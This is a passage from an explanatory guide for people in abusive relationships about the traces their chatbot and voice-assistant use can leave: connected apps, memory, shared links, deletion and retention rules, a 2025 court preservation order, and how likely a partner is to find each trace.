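The card is also worth checking for the account name. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that people have been able to connect several Google accounts to ChatGPT at once since 28 August 2026. A woman who connects both her own account and a joint household account could easily approve an event in the wrong calendar.

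ChatGPT lists connected apps in its settings under "Plugins", or under "Apps" in older versions. Google also lists the outside services connected to an account. Techlicious' *How to Disconnect Third-Party Apps and Services from Your Google Account* says the details page also shows what information the user shares and when they gave access. Someone who opens a user's Google account could therefore learn that she uses ChatGPT, even if she has removed the app from her phone.

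Neither list seems to show each time the chatbot reads an email or a file, so she can't rely on them to find out whether someone has searched her inbox through ChatGPT. The search would normally leave a conversation in her chat history, but that person could delete it. Changes the chatbot makes are easier to spot, because a new event or draft appears in the connected app.

The app stays connected under a stricter permission setting. According to OpenAI, disconnecting it stops ChatGPT from reading anything more but doesn't delete existing chats or saved memories. Events that ChatGPT has already created stay in the calendar.

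### Assistants built into phones, speakers and browsers

People usually sign in to a chatbot app with their own account, but a built-in assistant often saves the conversation to whichever account is already on the device. In a shared home, that account may belong to someone else.

| Assistant | Where the conversation usually goes | Who else in the home may see or hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on a phone or in Chrome | The Google account in use | Anyone signed in to that account |
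| Gemini on a Google speaker | The speaker's Google account, or the user's own if the speaker recognises her voice | The speaker's owner, and people in the room |
| Alexa | The Amazon account that the device uses | The account holder, and people in the room |
| ChatGPT through Siri | The linked ChatGPT account, if there is one | Anyone signed in to that account |
| Apple's new Siri | iCloud | Anyone using a device with the same Apple account |
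| Copilot in Edge | Normally the Microsoft account in use | Anyone signed in to that account |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | The list of chats in WhatsApp | Anyone who can open WhatsApp on her phone or a linked computer |

Suppose a woman's husband set up the Google speaker in their kitchen, and she asks it what a divorce solicitor costs. If the speaker doesn't recognise her voice, it may store the request in his Google account, where he can read it, according to Google. He doesn't need access to her phone or accounts to do this. His account keeps the text of such requests but not the audio.

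Google keeps the record from the newer Gemini speakers for 18 months by default, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, and the account holder can change this.

If she sets up Voice Match, which teaches the speaker to recognise her voice, the speaker saves her requests in her own account instead of the owner's. In Guest Mode, Google automatically deletes requests from the owner's account, but she has to ask for it out loud, and anyone in the house can turn it off.

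A speaker can also read out private information. If her account is on the kitchen speaker and nobody has set up Voice Match, anyone in the house can ask for any information she has shared with it, which may include her calendar. Her husband could ask what is happening on Thursday and hear about the solicitor. Voice Match reduces this risk, but the speaker can still mistake his voice for hers. She can stop a speaker from giving out her calendar and reminders by turning off "personal results" for it in the Google Home app.

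Gemini speakers also now keep track of a conversation for up to 15 minutes, longer than they used to, according to Android Authority's *Google Home's latest update tackles one of voice control's biggest annoyances* (2026). It isn't clear whether one person's question could affect the answer to the next person who speaks, so a woman whose abusive husband may soon be in the room would be wise not to ask the speaker anything she wants to keep from him.

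Alexa can store her voice as well as her words. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device sends a recording of each request to Amazon, which also makes a written transcript. *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* says the account's history includes the recording, the transcript and Alexa's reply. A husband who controls the Amazon account could play the recordings and hear whether she sounded upset.

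Alexa voice history is available in the Alexa app, on the web and on Amazon's Echo Show screens. The account holder can filter it by device or profile, according to Amazon's *Review Your Alexa Voice History*. The newer version, Alexa+, also has a website that lists recent chats. Amazon's *Continue Chats with Alexa+ on Your Browser* says the list includes chats that began on a speaker and lets people download whole conversations.

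Adults in one home can use the same Alexa account through separate profiles. They can't switch to each other's profiles in the app, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, but that doesn't mean a profile hides anything from the account owner. For families who want Alexa+ on every device, one option Amazon suggests is to register all the devices under one account. This can put the history of every Alexa device in the house under one person's control.

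Deleting the Alexa history removes the recordings, transcripts and typed requests. Amazon may still keep reminders, notes, shopping lists and other things she has told Alexa, to keep those features working. So a reminder to call a refuge could still go off in the kitchen after she has deleted the request that created it.

Shared speakers can also reveal purchases. Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid's birthday* warns that anyone in the room can ask Alexa+ for the order history. The article is about spoiled birthday presents, but the same feature could expose the purchase of a book about divorce. The Alexa app has a setting that keeps product titles out of shopping notifications.

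On an iPhone, Siri can send a question to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* says the request is saved to the ChatGPT history only if someone has signed in to ChatGPT in the phone's Siri settings. This sign-in is separate from the one in the ChatGPT app. If a woman's husband linked his own account on a shared iPad, the questions she sends to ChatGPT through Siri could appear in his history.

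In June, Apple (2026) announced a new version of Siri with an app that syncs past conversations through iCloud. In Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*, a writer who tried the test version reports finding a chronological list of late-night questions on every device. The app can delete old chats automatically.

Apple says that its servers don't store the personal data they use to answer a request, and that Apple can't see that data. But if a woman shares an Apple account with her husband, her conversations with Siri may still appear on his phone. An Apple Watch can also show a suggestion to continue a recent conversation, which someone sitting beside her might notice.

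Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram and Facebook. A private conversation with it appears in the same list as her chats with friends, so someone who opens WhatsApp to look at her messages could come across it. If she asks Meta AI something in a group chat, everyone in the group can see the question and the answer.

Since December 2025, Meta has also used conversations with Meta AI to choose which ads and posts people see in most countries. Meta says it leaves out some sensitive topics, such as health and religion. A husband who sees an ad for a family lawyer in his wife's feed may ask her about it, even though the ad doesn't prove she discussed one with the chatbot.

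### Shared links

Most chatbots let people create a link to a conversation, for example to get a sister's opinion on a long reply. On a personal ChatGPT account, anyone who has the link can open it, and the user can't limit it to one person or set an expiry date, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

If a woman sends her sister a link to a ChatGPT conversation and her husband finds it in her messages, he can read the shared conversation without signing in to her account. Changing her password or locking the chat doesn't affect the link, although messages she sends while the chat is locked don't appear on the shared page.

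The shared page normally shows the conversation as it was when she created or last updated the link. It doesn't include her name by default, but some older links may show it. Anything she typed in that conversation about herself or her children is visible. She can also share a single reply instead of the whole chat.

In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation also removes its shared link. She can also delete the link and keep the chat. The settings list all her shared links under "Data controls", so someone signed in to her account can see which chats she has shared.

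But if her sister has used the link to continue the conversation in her own ChatGPT account, the sister has a separate copy that the woman can't delete. A screenshot or pasted text would also remain. Other chatbots may handle deletion differently, so it is safer to delete the link before the chat.

She can also share scheduled tasks. A link to her flat-search task would contain the full instructions and schedule, and the task's title may appear in the preview when she sends the link. Unlike a conversation link, a task link keeps working after she deletes the chat, until she deletes the task or the link itself.

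In 2025, ChatGPT had an option that let search engines find a shared chat, and some of these chats appeared in Google's results. AI Toolbox's *How to Share a ChatGPT Conversation Safely* says the people who shared them had assumed they were partly private. OpenAI removed the option that summer.

In August 2025, journalists found that search results included hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had only pressed the share button, and didn't need to choose a separate option for their conversations to appear in search engines.

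The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, had a public feed where users could post their conversations. By June, people had posted questions about their health, legal problems and relationships, and some apparently didn't realise that strangers could read them. Meta then added a clearer warning that users see before they post.

A post in such a feed could be worse for someone with an abusive partner than a page in search results, because the post may carry a name or profile picture. To find an anonymous page, the partner would have to search for the right words.

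OpenAI now says that shared pages aren't intended for search engines, but that this doesn't make them private. A partner is much more likely to find the link in the user's messages than on Google. The 2025 cases of shared chats appearing in search results matter mostly to people who shared a chat at the time, because web archives may still have copies of pages the companies have since removed from those results.

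### What the chatbot remembers

Memory consists of facts or summaries that a chatbot keeps from earlier chats and uses in later ones. It saves people from explaining their job or allergies each time. The chatbot can also bring up a fact from one conversation in an unrelated one.

Suppose the woman told ChatGPT last week that she might take the children to her sister's. Her husband picks up the shared tablet, which is still signed in to her account, and asks for cheap dinner ideas. The reply might suggest meals that are easy to make "in your sister's small kitchen", and he could learn of her plans without looking for them.

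This example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often such things happen. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for past information only when that is likely to improve the reply, but she can't predict which details it will use.

The reply may also lead her husband to the original conversation. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources below an answer, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email from a connected account, and he may be able to open them. Renaming the chat "Lasagne" wouldn't stop him from finding it this way.

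ChatGPT has two main kinds of memory. Saved memories are separate notes that the user asked for or that ChatGPT made by itself. ChatGPT can also refer to all of a user's past chats, a feature introduced on 10 April 2025 according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

Many accounts now also have a memory summary, an overview of what ChatGPT may use. She can read it in the settings to see what might come up, but so can anyone else who is signed in to her account. The summary leaves out some details, so sensitive ones may still be stored even if it looks harmless.

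Memory can also include things she never typed. If she has connected her email, ChatGPT may remember relevant information from a solicitor's message, though some connected sources don't allow this.

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. OpenAI says that to remove a remembered fact, she has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If she deletes only the memory, someone can still read the fact in the old chat.

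The other controls do less than their names may suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if someone turns memory back on. Locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from it.

Someone who deletes a chat may wrongly assume that everything has gone. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Participants were often unsure or mistaken about what companies do with their data, including how deletion works. Few did anything to protect themselves beyond saying less or deleting data. The study is small and isn't about partner abuse, but there is no obvious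 reason why people in abusive relationships would know more about chatbot memory than these participants did.

Claude, Gemini and Copilot have memory features too, each with its own settings. Alexa also remembers preferences from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, someone mentions liking Thai food and later gets matching restaurant suggestions. If Alexa gives those suggestions through a speaker, anyone in the room can hear them.

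### Daily summaries and yearly recaps

Some AI assistants can produce a daily summary without anyone asking a question. In December 2025, Google began testing an assistant called CC, which sends a morning email based on the user's Gmail, calendar and files. ChatGPT can write a similar briefing as a scheduled task.

Such a summary can reveal more than the messages it draws on. Her inbox might contain an email from a solicitor, a letter from a new school and a quote from a removal company, separated by hundreds of other messages. A briefing could list these three together, making it easy for her husband to see that she is planning to leave.

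ChatGPT can suggest prompts based on her connected apps. She can turn off "Suggested prompts" in the personalisation settings, if the option appears there. OpenAI says this doesn't disconnect the apps or stop existing scheduled tasks.

Yearly recaps cover a longer period but are usually vaguer. In December 2025, OpenAI offered "Your Year with ChatGPT" to many users in five English-speaking countries, including the US and the UK. It showed the main themes of a person's chats, along with statistics, a playful award and a picture. Only people who had turned on saved memories and the use of past chats could get it.

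A theme such as "family decisions" might mean little to a stranger. But people like to compare these recaps, often at Christmas, and a husband who has shown his wife his own may expect to see hers. If she knows the recap exists, she can look at it alone first.

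## Does deleting a chat or using a temporary chat remove the traces?

If the woman deletes her chat about custody, it disappears from the list on her phone at once, and from the shared tablet when the app there next refreshes. Her husband can then no longer open it on either device, but OpenAI may keep a copy on its servers for up to 30 more days.

A chat can therefore be hidden from a partner well before the provider has erased it. Traces can also remain after the provider has erased the chat. A month after a woman deletes a chat in the app, OpenAI may have no copy left, but the laptop's browser history may still show the chat's title and her husband may still have a screenshot, because deleting the chat doesn't affect either of those.

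### Archiving, deleting and removing the app

"Archive" and "Delete" are in the same ChatGPT menu, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* describes archiving as a way to clear clutter without losing conversations. An archived chat leaves the sidebar, but anyone signed in to the account can find it in the settings and restore it.

| Action in ChatGPT | What someone signed in to the account can still find | What OpenAI still has |
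|---|---|---|
| Archive a chat | The whole chat, in the settings or through search | The whole chat |
| Lock a chat | The whole chat, with the PIN or the device's own authentication | The whole chat |
| Delete one chat or all chats | Perhaps files and memories saved from them | A copy, normally for up to 30 days |
| Delete the account | Nothing, because nobody can sign in | The data for up to 30 days, and a limited part of it for longer |
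| Remove the app from a phone | Everything, on any other device | Everything |

OpenAI says that nobody, including its support staff, can restore a deleted chat. If an abusive partner signed in to the user's account and told OpenAI he had deleted a chat by mistake, he shouldn't be able to get it back.

ChatGPT can save files in a separate area called Library, or Space on some paid accounts, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* warns that they stay there after the chat is deleted. If she uploaded a photo of a solicitor's letter, she may have to delete the photo separately. Files she added to a project (a folder for related chats) stay until she deletes them or the project.

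Saved memories also have to be deleted separately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Deleting a chat does delete information it took from a connected app, such as a summary of an email, but the original email stays in the inbox.

Deleting the whole account removes much more, but a partner is also more likely to notice. If her husband tries to sign in afterwards, he gets an error message that the account "has been deleted or deactivated". The deletion is permanent, and she has to wait 30 days before opening a new account with the same email address.

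Deleting the account may not stop the payments either. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains that subscriptions bought through Apple continue until the customer cancels them. So ChatGPT receipts could keep arriving after the account is deleted, perhaps in the inbox of the husband who manages the family group.

Removing the app is the least effective option, because the chats stay in the account and reappear if she reinstalls it. The same is true on a Mac. Files uploaded through the Mac app are stored in the cloud and belong to the account, according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, so they remain after she removes the app.

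### How long the provider keeps a deleted chat

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they normally keep deleted chats for no more than 30 days. Google and Microsoft are less specific about deleted chats, but they set a default limit on how long they keep chats that nobody deletes.

| Service | If nobody deletes the chat | After someone deletes it | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | It stays in the account | OpenAI erases it within 30 days | Chats no longer linked to the account, and chats kept for security or legal reasons |
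| Claude | It stays in the account | Anthropic erases it within 30 days | Flagged chats, feedback, some training data, and chats kept for legal reasons |
| Gemini | Google deletes it after 18 months by default | Probably about two months | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |
| Copilot | Microsoft keeps it for 18 months by default | Unclear | Unclear |

The figure for Gemini comes from Google's general policy, under which full deletion has usually taken about two months. It isn't specific to Gemini.

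OpenAI's main exception is for chats it has already "de-identified", meaning it has removed their link to the user's account. The text may still exist, but a search of the account wouldn't find it.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives more detailed exceptions for Claude. Anthropic can keep chats that its automated systems flag as breaking its rules for up to two years, and the scores those systems assign for up to seven years. These systems could mistakenly flag a chat in which a woman quotes her husband's threats, even though quoting them doesn't break any rules.

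If she presses thumbs-up under a reply, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years.

Anthropic may also keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user has allowed it to train its models on them. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training that has already started or finished. This affects her privacy in general, but her husband has no practical way to look up her conversation in a trained model.

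Google has people read a sample of Gemini chats, and its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says deleting a chat doesn't delete a copy that reviewers have seen. Google separates these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It also asks people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which is hard advice to follow for someone who wants help with an abusive marriage.

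She can change Gemini's automatic deletion period from 18 months to three or 36, or turn automatic deletion off. Deleting Gemini activity doesn't remove what Gemini has saved in other services. Google also keeps some general information, such as how often she uses Gemini, until she deletes her Google account.

Microsoft released a new version of the Copilot app on 18 August 2026, with different privacy rules from the old one. In both versions she can delete a single chat or her whole history, but it isn't clear how soon Microsoft then erases its own copy.

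The older Copilot app also lists conversations started in Microsoft's office programs with the same personal account, so a question she asked in Word could appear there. She can hide these conversations in Copilot's settings, but that doesn't delete them.

### What a temporary chat leaves out

A temporary chat is a conversation that the service keeps out of the visible history. ChatGPT and Gemini use this name, while Claude calls it an incognito chat. It is unclear whether the current Copilot app has an equivalent.

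A temporary chat never enters the history, so no title appears in the sidebar and her husband can't find the conversation on the shared tablet. This makes it more useful than deleting an ordinary chat, because an ordinary chat is visible on every signed-in device from the first reply until she deletes it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep a copy of temporary chats for a short time. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's for up to 30 days, citing safety in *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, partly in case of a system failure, but may keep a chat for up to three years if the user sends feedback about it. None of the three normally uses these chats for training.

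A temporary ChatGPT conversation doesn't create new memories, but it may use old ones if the user chooses "Personalized" instead of "Unpersonalized" before the first message. She can't switch afterwards, and a personalized reply could mention something from an old memory, such as her plan to stay with her sister.

OpenAI added this choice in August 2026. Its release notes mentioned only paid plans, but Notebookcheck found both options on a free account in Germany. Someone who used temporary chats before then may assume that these chats still don't use anything ChatGPT has remembered.

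If she saves a temporary ChatGPT conversation to reread the advice later, it becomes a regular chat and appears in her history. ChatGPT may then use it for memory, even if she started it as "Unpersonalized", and may put any files she uploaded in Library.

According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, nobody can save a Claude incognito chat to the history or reopen it after closing it. Incognito chats also stay out of Claude's monthly recap. Claude doesn't use its existing memory in these chats, but it can still see the preferences in the user's profile.

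Incognito chats offer much weaker protection on a Claude plan for organisations, because the owner's data export includes them too. A husband who owns the family business's account may be able to read a conversation that never appeared in his wife's history.

A temporary chat is visible on the screen while it is open, so if her partner picks up her phone unlocked, he can read the conversation. Claude marks an incognito chat with a black border and a label, so he could also see that she had chosen to keep it private.

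The browser records a visit to a temporary chat unless she also uses a private window. The browser history won't contain the conversation, but the page's address may show that the chat was temporary, as ChatGPT's has in the past. A husband who sees that may wonder what she didn't want to save. It's also still possible for her keyboard to learn an unusual name she types and for the home router to record the connection.

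A personalised temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use connected apps, and anything it adds to those apps stays there. Some custom versions of ChatGPT also send information to outside companies, which OpenAI warns may keep it for longer than 30 days.

### The court order to keep deleted chats

For several months in 2025, the 30-day limit didn't apply to most ChatGPT users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, claiming that they had trained AI models on millions of its articles without permission. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" the chat records it would otherwise have deleted. According to the US law firm WSHB, the court did so because the records might contain evidence of copyright infringement.

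The court wanted to protect evidence about newspaper articles, but the order also covered private conversations. It applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and to most businesses that built their own products on OpenAI's models. It didn't apply to Enterprise and Edu accounts, or to businesses whose agreements with OpenAI prevented any storage. If a woman deleted a chat in June 2025, or used a temporary one, OpenAI therefore had to keep a copy indefinitely.

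The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) responded on 12 June with *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (2025). In it, NNEDV's president, Stephanie Love-Patterson, warned that survivors might ask a chatbot sensitive questions believing the conversation was private or temporary. She feared that the stored records could lead to "exposure, misuse, or weaponization in court".

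In *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted*, Torek (2025), an attorney who works on technology safety at NNEDV, pointed out that courts often tell companies to keep their business records during a lawsuit. This order was unusual because it covered material that users had tried to erase. Torek also worried about data breaches and about later lawsuits in which other people might ask for the same records.

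OpenAI objected to the order too, and appealed it. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company called the newspaper's demand an overreach. It said it was storing the records in a separate, secure system that only a small legal and security team could use, and that the records would not automatically go to the newspaper or anyone else.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company announced this on 22 October. But it continued to store a limited set of user records from April to September 2025 because the newspaper still wanted specific data. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

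A chat she deletes today is under the normal 30-day rule again. If she lives in the US and deleted a chat in the summer of 2025, a copy may still exist. Another court could issue a similar order to OpenAI or a different company, and Torek argues that providers should tell users when this happens.

Her husband couldn't open the stored copies of the chats even if he had her password and her unlocked phone. They aren't in her ChatGPT account, so they don't appear in the sidebar, in search or in an export.

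### When a court could require her chats

A divorce or custody case could also let him see her conversations. Each side can usually ask the other for documents relevant to the dispute, a process called discovery in the US and disclosure in England. WSHB expects courts to treat chatbot conversations like emails and text messages, which people have long had to hand over if they are relevant.

Suppose the husband's lawyer asks for all her chatbot conversations about the children since January. The request goes to her, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI having kept a copy. Her lawyer can object that the request is too broad or that the chats aren't relevant, and a judge may limit what she has to hand over. If the judge allows the request, she may have to provide chats that her husband couldn't have found on the tablet.

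She may have written them without thinking about how they would sound in court. In one she asks whether she would have to tell the school if she and the children moved to her mother's. His lawyer could present that as a plan to take the children from their father. Torek notes that people often use digital evidence to attack someone's credibility or fitness, which in a custody case means fitness as a parent.

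A lawyer could also send the chatbot company a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, but this is harder. US law generally stops email providers from giving the contents of messages to private parties in a lawsuit, although it isn't settled how far that law covers chatbots. The company also can't hand over a chat it has already erased.

OpenAI says it can use the records from 2025 only to meet legal obligations, but an order from another court could be one. Getting such an order would be slow and uncertain for her husband, who would first have to persuade a judge that he couldn't get the information from her.

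Torek and WSHB describe what could happen, but neither cites a family case in which it did. WSHB's example of chats as evidence is the investigation into the Pacific Palisades wildfire in California, where officials used images made with ChatGPT, among other evidence, to connect a suspect to the fire. Criminal investigators can get a search warrant, but a husband can't.

Protection-order hearings often take place within days or weeks, which leaves less time for large document requests, but either side may bring what they already have. Her partner could show the judge a screenshot from the shared tablet without requesting anything from her or OpenAI, although the judge may refuse to consider it if her partner got it unlawfully.

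WSHB also warns that people who expect a court case may have a duty to keep relevant chats, so she should ask a lawyer before deleting any.

In the US, the main confidentiality rules depend on who receives the information. They don't protect a conversation about abuse just because the subject is private, though many people assume the law does.

| US rule | Whom or what it covers | Does it normally cover ChatGPT and similar chatbots? |
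|---|---|---|
| Violence Against Women Act (VAWA) and Victims of Crime Act (VOCA) | Victim services that receive federal money, which need a survivor's written consent to share identifying details | No |
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Health information held by medical providers, insurers and companies that work for them | No |
| Attorney-client privilege | Confidential communication between a client and a lawyer | Unlikely |

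Torek accepts that a company could build an AI tool that meets these rules, for example for a shelter to use with its clients. The popular chatbots mostly aren't set up this way. If the woman tells an advocate at a federally funded shelter that she plans to leave on Friday, VAWA generally bars the advocate from sharing her name or details without her written consent, but it doesn't apply if she types the same sentence into her own ChatGPT account.

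## Which traces could an abusive partner realistically see?

An abusive partner needs only the victim's passcode to read the chats on her phone, but he would need a court order to get her deleted chats from OpenAI. Some traces can exist for years without him seeing them, while others appear on screens he already looks at every day.

### What each kind of access shows

The table covers each kind of access separately. "Use" means the trace shows only that she used a chatbot, while "subject" means it also shows what she asked about. "Part" means it shows some of the words in the chat, and "no" means he can't see the trace with that access alone. The entries assume ordinary settings and that she hasn't hidden or deleted anything.

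| Trace | Glance access | Device access | Account access | Administrator access | Technical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | Use, if the icon is on screen | Use | Use, in the download history | Perhaps use, in the family's app list | Use |
| Conversation title | Subject, if the list is open | Subject | Subject | No | Subject |
| Saved conversation | Part, if it is open | Full text | Full text | No, except on some business plans | Full text |
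| Temporary chat, once closed | No | No | No | No, except on some business plans | Full text, if software recorded it |
| Browser history, tabs and suggestions | Perhaps subject | Use, often subject | Use, often subject, if the browser syncs | No | Use, often subject |
| Keyboard suggestions | No | A few words | No | No | A few words |
| Notification | Use, perhaps subject | Use, perhaps subject | Perhaps, on another signed-in device | No | Use, perhaps subject |
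| Email from the service | Perhaps subject, in a preview | Use, perhaps subject | Use, perhaps subject | No | Use, perhaps subject |
| Receipt | No | Use | Use | Use | Use |
| Screen-time report | No | Use | Perhaps use, with a shared Apple account | Normally no, for an adult | Use |
| Router log | No | No | No | Use | Use |
| Data export | No | Full text, if the file is there | Full text | No, except on some business plans | Full text |
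| Phone backup | No | Use | Use | No | Perhaps full text |
| App's own files | No | Perhaps full text on a computer, not on a phone | No | No | Perhaps full text |
| Screenshot | No | Part | Part, if photos sync | No | Part |
| Calendar event | Subject, in a reminder | Subject | Subject | Subject, in a family calendar | Subject |
| Chatbot memory | No | Subject | Subject | No | Perhaps subject |
| Request to a smart speaker | Full text, if he hears it | Perhaps full text | Full text, if saved to her account | Full text, if saved to his account | Full text |
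| Shared link | No | Full text | Full text | No | Full text |

A husband who pays the phone bill and manages the family group mostly sees names, dates and prices through that administrator access. The main places where he could see more are a family calendar, a speaker connected to his own account and a chatbot plan owned by his business.

Access to her accounts reveals much more, and a partner can use it from anywhere. A partner who can get into her phone usually has this access too, because the phone is already signed in to her email and chatbot.

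### Which traces he is most likely to see

An abusive partner is more likely to see a trace if he already has the access it requires and needs no technical skill to find it. He is also more likely to see it if it appears while he is doing something else, or if looking at it doesn't alert his partner. Alerts only deter abusers who want to stay hidden, and some openly demand the phone.

The next table ranks the traces by these criteria for a partner who lives with her. The ranking is a judgement, since most rows have no measurements.

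| Likelihood | Trace | Access he needs | Could he see it without looking for it? | Skill | Does she get an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Chats and titles on a signed-in device | Device or account | Yes, the titles | None | No |
| Very high | Notifications | Glance | Yes | None | No |
| High | Browser suggestions, tabs and history | Device, or account with browser sync | Yes, suggestions and tabs | Very little | No |
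| High | Calendar reminders and synced screenshots | Glance, device or a shared calendar or album | Yes | None | No |
| High | Emails and receipts | Device, account or administrator | Sometimes | Very little | No |
| Medium | Chats opened through a new sign-in | Account | No | Little | Often |
| Medium | Speaker history | Account or administrator | Sometimes | Little | No |
| Medium | Router log | Administrator | No | Some | No |
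| Low | A new data export | Account | No | Little | Usually |
| Low | Chats recorded by monitoring software | Technical | No | Some | Usually not |
| Very low | Text recovered from backups or app files | Technical | No | A lot | No |

The traces that are easiest to find aren't always the most revealing. A notification may show only the word "ChatGPT", while a data export contains every saved chat. A signed-in device is the easiest place to look and also one of the most revealing.

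### How often partners look

In Pew Research Center's *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (2020), 34% of US adults with a partner admitted that they had looked through their partner's phone without the partner's knowledge. Pew's detailed results cover 4,860 adults surveyed from 16 to 28 October 2019, 42% of whom considered this never acceptable.

The 34% includes people who looked once as well as people who look every night, so it doesn't measure abuse. Some people probably didn't admit to looking. The question also leaves out partners who look openly. *Am I Being Tracked & Monitored?* describes abusers who get into a device through threats, guilt or intimidation, and a woman who hands over her phone out of fear knows that her partner is reading it.

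ChatGPT didn't exist in 2019. By February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots, according to a Pew survey of 5,119 people cited in News Anyway's *AI Chatbot Relationship Advice Is Reshaping Intimacy, Experts Warn* (2026). Anyone who searches a partner's phone today is therefore far more likely to find a chatbot on it than in 2019. Multiplying the two percentages wouldn't show how many people have read a partner's chats, because someone who opens the text messages may never open the chatbot.

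News Anyway also cites a YouGov survey, published in July 2026, in which 13% of US adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they hadn't told a human, and 9% had hidden from a partner or relative how much they use AI. If someone hiding their AI use has a controlling partner, an app icon or a receipt could be enough to start an argument.

At computer-security clinics, trained technologists advise some survivors about their devices and accounts. Gupta and colleagues, two of whom are consultants at a clinic in Madison, Wisconsin, cite reports in which 63% to 80% of partner violence cases involved technology. They describe most stalking through smartphones as UI-bound, meaning the abuser uses ordinary screens and menus. They also mention spyware, and "dual-use" apps that have a legitimate purpose, such as finding a child's phone, but can also help someone monitor an adult.

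Their overview doesn't give separate counts of clinic clients who had shared accounts and clients who had spyware. Freed and colleagues (2018) found that most attacks needed no advanced skill. That finding only loosely supports the order in the table, because spyware is harder to notice than a shared account.

### What abusive partners admit to

Most of this research relies on reports from survivors and the professionals who help them. *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse* (Bellini, 2024) instead combines seven studies of 152 abusive partners in programmes meant to change their behaviour. The studies took place between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

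Bellini counted 56 accounts of offensive or threatening messages, 43 of destroyed devices and 27 of monitoring. Most of the monitoring described was simple, such as installing a home security system or following a partner through public websites. One man called his wife to ask where she was, and she hung up. He then put the family on a location-sharing app and considered the "problem solved".

Some participants claimed skills they almost certainly didn't have. One boasted that he could steer the Wi-Fi waves at home to turn his partner's devices on and off. Bellini suggests that such men may exaggerate to scare a partner or impress the group, or may misunderstand the technology. So an abuser's claim that he can see everything on a phone is poor evidence that he can.

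The study is less helpful on reading a partner's phone, the method that matters most for chatbots. Participants who admitted to abusing technology described destroying devices, sending threats and tracking locations. They rarely spoke of reading a partner's phone themselves, and more often accused their partners of spying on them.

This doesn't mean abusers rarely read phones. People in such a programme have reasons to leave out whatever makes them look bad, and one man who first said he had destroyed a single laptop later admitted to destroying several. Survivors and the professionals who support them do describe abusers who search phones.

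Some participants described controlling their partners as protecting them. One had kept his children off social media and then kept his partner off it too, saying it was "not safe for her either". A husband who thinks this way may check his wife's phone in front of her and expect her to be grateful, so a sign-in alert wouldn't stop him.

None of this research measures how often abusive partners find chatbot conversations, and nobody seems to have published a figure.

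### People who have read a partner's chats

Several published accounts describe people reading a partner's chatbot history. None presents the relationship as abusive, but they show how people came across the chats.

In Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, Lindsey Hall, a writer from Texas, describes using her sleeping boyfriend's laptop after her phone died while she was sending a work email. He had already given her the password. She opened ChatGPT to check the email's tone and saw a conversation in the sidebar called "relationship issues and uncertainty".

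The conversation was nearly two months long and full of his doubts about her. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *'I'm Just Not Proud of Her'*, Hall admits that she invaded his privacy. But she hadn't opened the laptop to spy on him, and the chat's title led her to the conversation.

A woman whom Bustle calls Claire read her boyfriend's ChatGPT chats from Canada while he was in England. She signed in to his account with an email address and password he had shared when she helped him organise his inbox. His latest question was how to explain the breakup. When she told him she had heard he wanted to leave her, he asked who had told her.

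Ahmad, a 27-year-old Nigerian, told the online magazine Zikoko that he gave his girlfriend his phone so she could ask an AI to compare two cities. She went through his ChatGPT history and then signed in to his account on her own device. A few days later she sent him screenshots, and he learned that she had also shown his chats to her friends.

Ahmad's girlfriend needed his phone only briefly, because once she had signed in on her own device, she could keep reading after giving it back. Neither Ahmad's story nor Claire's mentions a sign-in alert, though one may have arrived without the owner noticing.

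In both cases, the chat's owner found out because the person who read it said something. Bored Panda's *Woman Accidentally Sees Her Girlfriend’s ChatGPT History, And She Can’t Unsee It* retells a Reddit post by a woman who stayed silent. She had borrowed her girlfriend's phone and found questions about breaking up and meeting someone more compatible, but she couldn't mention them without admitting she had seen the chat. Stories like hers rarely become public, because the owner doesn't know that anyone has read the chat.

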